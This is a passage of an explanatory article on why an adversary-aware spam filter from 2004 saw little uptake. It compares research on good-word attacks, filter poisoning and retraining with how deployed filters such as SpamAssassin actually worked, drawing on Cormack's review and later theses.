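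Sorting words by type does not depend on position, so this trick does not affect it. Disguising the spam words would be a better attack, because the filter would not put a misspelt "mortgage" in the spam-like part until it had learned the new spelling. The 2008 tests did not include disguised words.

Jorgensen and colleagues also attacked a filter based on data compression. It builds one compression model from spam and another from legitimate mail, and classifies a message by which model compresses it better. In its standard setting the filter reads only the first 2,500 bytes, which cut off much of the padding at the end. When they let it read 10,000 bytes, it caught 62.7% of the spam with 500 words added. Reading only the top of a message is an easy partial defence, but it stops working if spammers put the padding first.

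Jorgensen and colleagues also repeated the retraining experiment. With ten good words added to half of the training spam, logistic regression caught about 75% of the spam in the 500-word test, and naive Bayes about 66%. The filter that sorts words by type fell slightly, to about 88%, but was still the best. Once the training spam contained 30 added words, padding made test messages easier to catch. Jorgensen and colleagues warned that retraining works only if spammers use the same good words in new mail as in the mail the filter has learned from. In their test, the words added to the training and test mail came from the same list of 1,000. They claimed that their own filter has the advantage of needing no examples of padded mail.

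### The 2004 filter against these attacks

Dalvi and colleagues' method had almost completely undone the effect of word insertion, but only against the spammer they had modelled. Lowd and Meek wrote that it remained to be seen whether the approach worked against "imperfect yet tenacious adversaries".

The 20 words allowed in the 2004 test were enough to disguise every spam message in the linguistics collection. On the Hotmail filter, the best list found by probing needed 29 words to get half of the blocked spam through, and guessing needed 112. These results can't be compared directly, because the linguistics mail probably supplied stronger good words and the 2004 filter blocked far less legitimate mail. The 2004 spammer also knew every weight, and a spammer with that knowledge might have needed far fewer than 29 words against the Hotmail filter, since the minimum was eight. Twenty words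 is a plausible limit for a spammer who knows the weights, but much too low for one who guesses.

The size of the limit matters less than where the spammer stops, because padding well beyond the threshold defeats the 2004 correction. A spammer who guesses cannot see the threshold, so he adds the same amount of padding to every message. Adding 112 well-chosen words moves the median blocked message to the Hotmail threshold, and half of the formerly blocked spam falls below it. The correction can affect only messages within one word's weight of the threshold, which is at most 0.13 on Lowd and Meek's scale. If he doubles the padding, the median message falls a full unit below the threshold, more than seven times that distance, so the adversary-aware filter would deliver it.

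The simulated spammer in the retraining test stops adding words as soon as his message gets through, as the 2004 method predicts, but he draws the words at random from a list of 1,000. Many of his messages would therefore lack the words that the adversary-aware filter expects, and would get past it unless it also counted ties.

Later security research treated overshooting as the normal case. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes a way to test filters in which the attacker may change up to a fixed number of words in each spam message to lower its score as much as possible. With a limit of four words, the attacker in the linguistics example would add all four good words, and that version gets past the adversary-aware filter.

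These calculations cannot replace tests of the filter itself. Lowd and Meek, Webb and colleagues, and Jorgensen and colleagues all tested word insertion but did not include the 2004 filter among the defences, although Jorgensen and colleagues named the 2004 paper as one of their main inspirations. Naveiro and colleagues, who built directly on that paper, compared their version with ordinary naive Bayes. If anyone outside the original team has compared the 2004 filter directly with retraining or with a filter that judges messages in parts, the result is not well known. The 2008 set-up would suit such a test because it uses public mail in date order and padding of known strength.

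*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) still covers good word attacks, and cites the finding that multiple-instance filters withstand them better than naive Bayes, logistic regression or support vector machines. This shows that researchers are still interested in word insertion, but it is weaker evidence about what spammers send. The mid-2000s sources give more direct evidence of spammers' practice, but even Jorgensen and colleagues, who called good words one of the techniques spammers used most often, did not report how much spam contained them.

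## What deployed mail filters did instead

Developers of deployed filters relied heavily on evidence that the 2004 method leaves out, such as where a message came from and where its links led. It is hard to establish whether any of them also tried the 2004 correction.

Cormack's 2008 review cites "Adversarial Classification" as a reference for the general problem of filtering against an opponent, but reports no result for its method. Cormack considered several hundred articles, software documents and commercial reports, and kept the roughly one third that described a filter and gave a usable test of it. The review cannot rule out that someone used the method, because the commercial filters it covers are black boxes, and a vendor who could predict spammers' next disguise would have had good reason to keep that secret. Accounts from that period also cannot show what Gmail or Microsoft's mail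 services run in 2026.

### Evidence from outside the text

According to Cormack, nearly all filters in use by 2008 relied on hand-written rules, machine learning or both. SpamAssassin, a free filter he calls ubiquitous, had come to combine both. It runs about 800 tests on each message, and each test that applies adds or subtracts points. If the total exceeds a threshold, normally 5, the filter marks the message as spam. The learned word filter supplies only one of the test results.

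Cormack prints the tally for a message with a link to vvesternunion.biz, spelled with two v's in place of the w:

| Test | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Link appears on one shared blocklist | 4.1 |
| Link appears on a second blocklist | 3.0 |
| Link is in the .biz domain | 2.0 |
| Sender line lacks a real name | 1.0 |
| No "To" or "Cc" line | 0.1 |
| Learned word filter gives a spam probability of 52% | 0.0 |
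| Total | 10.2 |

The word filter's result was inconclusive and added no points. The two blocklists added 7.1 points, enough by themselves to mark the message as spam. Padding the text with good words would have changed only the word filter's result, which would have had to fall below −5 for the message to get through.

Other lists cover the machines that send mail. Mail servers look up the sender's network address in these lists while a message is arriving. The operators compile the lists partly from spam traps, which are email addresses with no legitimate use, so anything sent to them must be spam. They also list the kind of network address that internet providers assign temporarily to home users, because hijacked home computers send a large fraction of spam. A spammer cannot escape such a list by rewriting his message, so he has to find a machine that isn't listed yet. Cormack mentions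 newly hijacked computers as one of the usual disguises.

Some filters also share information about the messages themselves. A spammer mails nearly the same text to many people, so somebody has usually seen it before. If n people receive a message and the first to report it protects everybody else, only one copy in n gets through. In practice, spammers sent thousands of copies within minutes, before anyone could react, and varied each copy slightly so that it would not match the reported one.

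Several large mail providers had also begun to use SPF, Sender-ID and DKIM to check whether a message came from the domain it claimed. Cormack wrote that these were far from universal and that nobody yet knew their effect.

Hotmail collected training data by asking volunteers to label some of the messages they received, and Lowd and Meek used this mail in their experiments. Each volunteer labelled too few messages to train a personal filter, so Lowd and Meek trained their filters on all the volunteers' mail together, using features from the message headers as well as the words. Their experiments show what data Hotmail collected, but not necessarily what filters it ran. The labels were imperfect; Cormack cites a finding that Hotmail users misjudged about 3% of a random selection of their own mail.

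### How well the filters worked

The largest independent tests of spam filters took place from 2005 to 2007 at the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US standards institute NIST runs. Thirty-five groups submitted filters, and the organisers tested them on ten collections totalling 721,461 messages. In the main test, each filter classified the messages one at a time and received the correct label after each one.

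In Cormack's summary of the laboratory results, filters that learned from the content of messages blocked about 0.2% of legitimate mail and missed about 2% of spam. Commercial products did roughly as well on live mail. *Network World* published a test that sent the same two weeks of mail through 41 products, which could fetch updates from their makers but got no corrections from users. Cormack lists results for ten of them, which blocked between 0.12% and 1.05% of the legitimate messages and missed between 1% and 14% of the spam. The lower blocking rates are uncertain because 0.12% of the 2,386 legitimate messages is three messages.

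In the 2004 simulation, the plain filter caught no spam once the spammer could add words. Filters tested on real mail did not fail this way, although spammers had been padding their messages for years by then. Real spammers evidently knew less about the filters' weights than the simulated one did, or did not fully use what they knew.

These tests also bear on a popular belief. Cormack writes that people commonly expect filtering methods to become obsolete as quickly as somebody invents them. He does not test this directly, but his results allow a rough check, because he and his colleagues captured one person's mail on three occasions. Between 2004 and 2007, the share of spam in that mail rose from 82% to 95%. The table shows how three learning methods did on each collection. The numbers are the chance, in percent, that a filter rates a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random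 spam message, so lower is better:

| Method | First collection | Second collection | Third collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMC (data compression) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.022 |
| PPM (data compression) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.023 |
| OSBF-Lua (pairs of nearby words) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.028 |

None of the three filters got worse over time, but the test was easy because an ideal user corrected every mistake immediately and spammers had no reason to target research filters. The filters made more errors when corrections arrived late, and did much worse when only some recipients gave feedback. The learning methods held up with a steady supply of fresh labels, but a filter trained once and never updated might still have lost accuracy quickly.

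### Small adjustments and new tactics

The 2004 model has a spammer who alters a few words in each message, and some real spammers behaved similarly. Cormack writes that spammers routinely installed SpamAssassin and tested their messages against it, which its published rules made easier. The assumption that the spammer knows the rules is quite realistic for such a filter, but less so for whatever the filter has learned from a particular user's mail.

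Spam also changed in ways unrelated to word choice. By Cormack's account, most spam around 1997 came from small operators openly advertising their wares. A decade later, organised crime had overtaken them, and its spam supported identity theft, stock fraud and the hijacking of more computers. Spammers put their text into distorted images, which a word filter cannot read. They forged sender addresses taken from the web, hoping the recipient had approved one of them. Cormack received a disproportionate amount of spam that appeared to come from his co-authors. Some messages had no link or sales vocabulary for a filter to check, only an odd phrase such as "platypus race", so that a curious reader would search for it and find the spammer's page.

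Sometimes spammers made no adjustment at all. Under greylisting, a mail server refuses a message at first and invites the sender to try again, which ordinary mail software does automatically. A spammer could defeat the method by retrying, but estimates of the share who did not bother ran as high as 80%. Moving on was rational, because mail is so cheap to send that one response in 10,000 messages can make spam profitable, and a single blocked message is hardly worth any effort. The simulated spammer in the 2004 tests, by contrast, disguised nearly every blocked message.

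Bruce Guenter has kept a longer record since 1998 by collecting the mail sent to decoy addresses. Bhuthegowda (2018) used its messages from 2000 to 2016 in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, a master's thesis at the University of Oregon. He combined each year's spam with legitimate mail from Enron, trained a logistic regression filter on the mixture, and tested it on the other years.

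The filter trained on mail from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly after 2001 and then levelled off. The filters trained on mail from 2005, 2010 and 2015 did well on mail from every year. The most informative features changed a great deal. In 2000 and 2001, "Viagra", "free" and "money" had large weights, and medical and vulgar words were among the strongest signs of spam. By 2015 and 2016, the strongest signs were domain names and character encodings, such as "ru" for Russian web addresses and "shift_jis", an encoding for Japanese text.

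That looks like a change of tactics, and Bhuthegowda suggests that spammers adopted new encodings to evade filters. He also suggests that the legitimate mail, which all came from Enron and mostly dated from around 2000 and 2001, may have lacked those encodings simply because of its age. Any later message with a Japanese encoding would then look like spam. The use of one company's old mail may also explain why the later filters did so well on every year. The strongest signs of legitimate mail included business phrases and the first names "dave" and "daren", so the filters had partly learned to recognise Enron's mail. The archive from 2000 was also small, which may account for the first filter's poor result.

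The archive's yearly word weights cannot show how a spammer edited a particular message, so spammers may have made small adjustments from week to week. But the archive and Cormack's account together suggest that over several years spammers changed what they sold, how they sent it and how they presented it. The 2004 method predicts none of these changes because it can only select from alterations that its designer has listed in advance.

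### Possible reasons for the low uptake

The following facts are documented, but their connection with the 2004 method's low uptake is an inference, because none of them comes from a developer who considered the filter and turned it down.

**Evidence beyond words** probably mattered most. A filter that also checks links and senders loses less accuracy when a spammer adds good words, so correcting for those words helps it less. The vvesternunion.biz message is only one example, and broader test results are mixed. On one person's mail, SpamAssassin's learned filter had an error of 0.15% on the ranking measure used above, and combining it with the hand-written rules reduced this to 0.06%. On a public collection from 2005, the combination had an error of 0.345%, worse than the 0.059% of the learned filter alone. Tests on stored mail may undervalue the rules because, as Cormack notes, it is hard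 to reproduce what a blacklist contained on the day a message arrived.

Retraining was a simpler remedy for the same problem. It undid the damage from inserted words in Lowd and Meek's experiment, and it needs no estimate of the spammer's costs. According to the Virus Bulletin article on POPFile, a filter that learns from one person's corrections, users reported that it missed less than 1% of their spam on average. That figure comes from users' own reports, not a controlled measurement.

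Filters that retrain on new mail are still vulnerable to planted messages. In a 2008 paper on disabling SpamBayes, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues simulated an attacker who sends messages that each contain an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it. The attack is less subtle than 1% suggests because the messages are so long. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail.

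Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trained a small filter with and without each suspect message, and rejected the message if it caused too many errors on legitimate mail. In a preliminary experiment this caught every dictionary message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. The defence failed against an attacker who wanted to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, because the damage did not show up on existing mail. Designers who relied on retraining therefore still had to consider an opponent, though this one wanted to block legitimate mail rather than get spam through, as the spammer did in the 2004 game.

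The move away from naive Bayes began in filters that were still called "Bayesian". Cormack points out that many of these filters are not Bayesian. SpamBayes, for example, gives each word a spam score, keeps only the most informative words, and combines their scores with a statistical test that Ronald Fisher devised for pooling separate results. According to Nelson and colleagues, Bogofilter and the learned part of SpamAssassin use the same basic algorithm.

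The 2004 method searches for the spammer's best disguise by adding up a fixed drop in log odds for each new word. In SpamBayes, a word's effect depends on the other words in the message, since a strong new word can push a weaker one out of the calculation. Someone would therefore have had to work out the spammer's best move again for each of these filters. This is an inference from how the algorithms work, and it does not show that anyone tried and gave up.

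Later filters moved further from naive Bayes. On the 2005 public collection, Bogofilter's ranking error was 0.048%. A filter based on data compression achieved 0.013%, and a support vector machine that looked at every run of four characters achieved 0.009%. Using short runs of characters also makes some disguises less effective. A word-based filter treats "mortgage" with one letter changed as a new word, but most of the word's four-character runs stay the same unless the change falls near the middle. For a developer who wanted fewer errors, switching to a different learning method was a better-tested option than correcting naive Bayes.

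**The spammer's unknown costs** were an obstacle to applying the theory directly. Bhuthegowda, who built on it fourteen years later, wrote that the right cost for a change could be tricky to find, since replacing the word that sells the product costs more than replacing any other. He drew his costs at random from between 1 and 3. This seems a weaker reason for low uptake than the ones above, because a low guess at the spammer's gain is fairly safe. The form of the spammer's costs is harder to guess, and the evidence discussed here includes no published account of it for a real spammer. Greylisting suggests that the effort of dealing with one more server can matter more to a spammer than the cost of changing a few words.

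A spammer who departs from the model can get past the correction by sending his message unaltered or by adding more words than he needs. Developers may not have known this, since the 2004 paper did not analyse it, but they did know that spammers kept finding tricks outside any fixed list. The Virus Bulletin article demonstrates one that the 2004 tests with added words could not have represented, which is to repeat a single word many times. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, and its figures for "one" were 53.6% legitimate and 46.4% spam. Each occurrence lowered the log odds of spam by 0.14, so a thousand of them lowered it by 143, taking a pharmacy advertisement from +8.7 to −134.

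A filter with one yes-or-no feature per word would count "one" only once, so the spammer modeled in the 2004 method would gain nothing by repeating it, and the method would never predict that he would. The article's remedies were to cap the number of times a word counts, ignore more common words, or ignore words that are nearly neutral. Each takes a few lines of code and requires no model of the spammer.

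Any new filtering method was risky to adopt because it might block legitimate mail. The 2004 tests were too small to show how often the corrected filter would do so, and the best commercial products already blocked only about one legitimate message in 800. Cormack warns that wrongly blocked messages are rare events whose causes and consequences "defeat statistical inference", and gives an example from his own mailbox. Spammers had forged his address, so he was receiving many delivery failures for messages he had never sent. He wrote a rule to block any message that quoted his address without his name, since his real mail always included both. The rule worked very well until it blocked a reply from a foreign embassy about a visa application, because the embassy had stripped his name from the quoted text.

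Like the 2004 correction, his rule relies on a small detail as proof that only a spammer could have produced the message. Both fail when an honest sender happens to produce the same detail. No one knows how often the correction would have failed this way in a general mailbox, and a provider would have had to test it on its own customers' mail to find out.

Finally, developers may not have been following academic research. Cormack describes practitioners who were mainly trying to cope, academics who treated spam as an application of machine learning, and commercial developers with their own interests. He says these groups had limited interaction, which would have slowed the spread of any academic method. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because naive Bayes also came from researchers and reached most anti-spam products within about six years.

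### Training on predicted disguises

Outside mail services, Li and colleagues' retraining method and the Madrid group's defences still used the idea of predicting the spammer's next move.

In a thesis that Daniel Lowd supervised, Bhuthegowda compared training on predicted disguises with ordinary retraining on email. He divided 30,540 messages, half spam and half legitimate, into ten batches. He trained a filter on the first batch, and a simulated spammer who knew the filter's weights then disguised the spam in the second. He then retrained the filter and repeated the process through the remaining batches. The spammer had a fixed limit on changes to each message. He set the filter's threshold to block 3% or 5% of legitimate mail.

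Some versions of the filter trained on only the latest batch, while others kept all the earlier ones. They also differed in whether they trained on the original spam or the predicted disguises. Bhuthegowda repeated the comparison on 500 different samples of the mail.

When the spammer removed telltale words, the filter trained on the disguised versions of all the batches so far did best, and one trained on both originals and disguises did nearly as well. A filter that kept all the original mail but never saw a disguise got gradually worse. This supports the 2004 paper's central idea, though the costs were random and the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the designer expected.

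Predicting the disguises brought no clear advantage when the spammer added words, the attack that the 2004 filter handled best. A filter trained only on a growing collection of ordinary mail did about as well as filters trained on the disguises, even when the spammer's budget was ten times as large.
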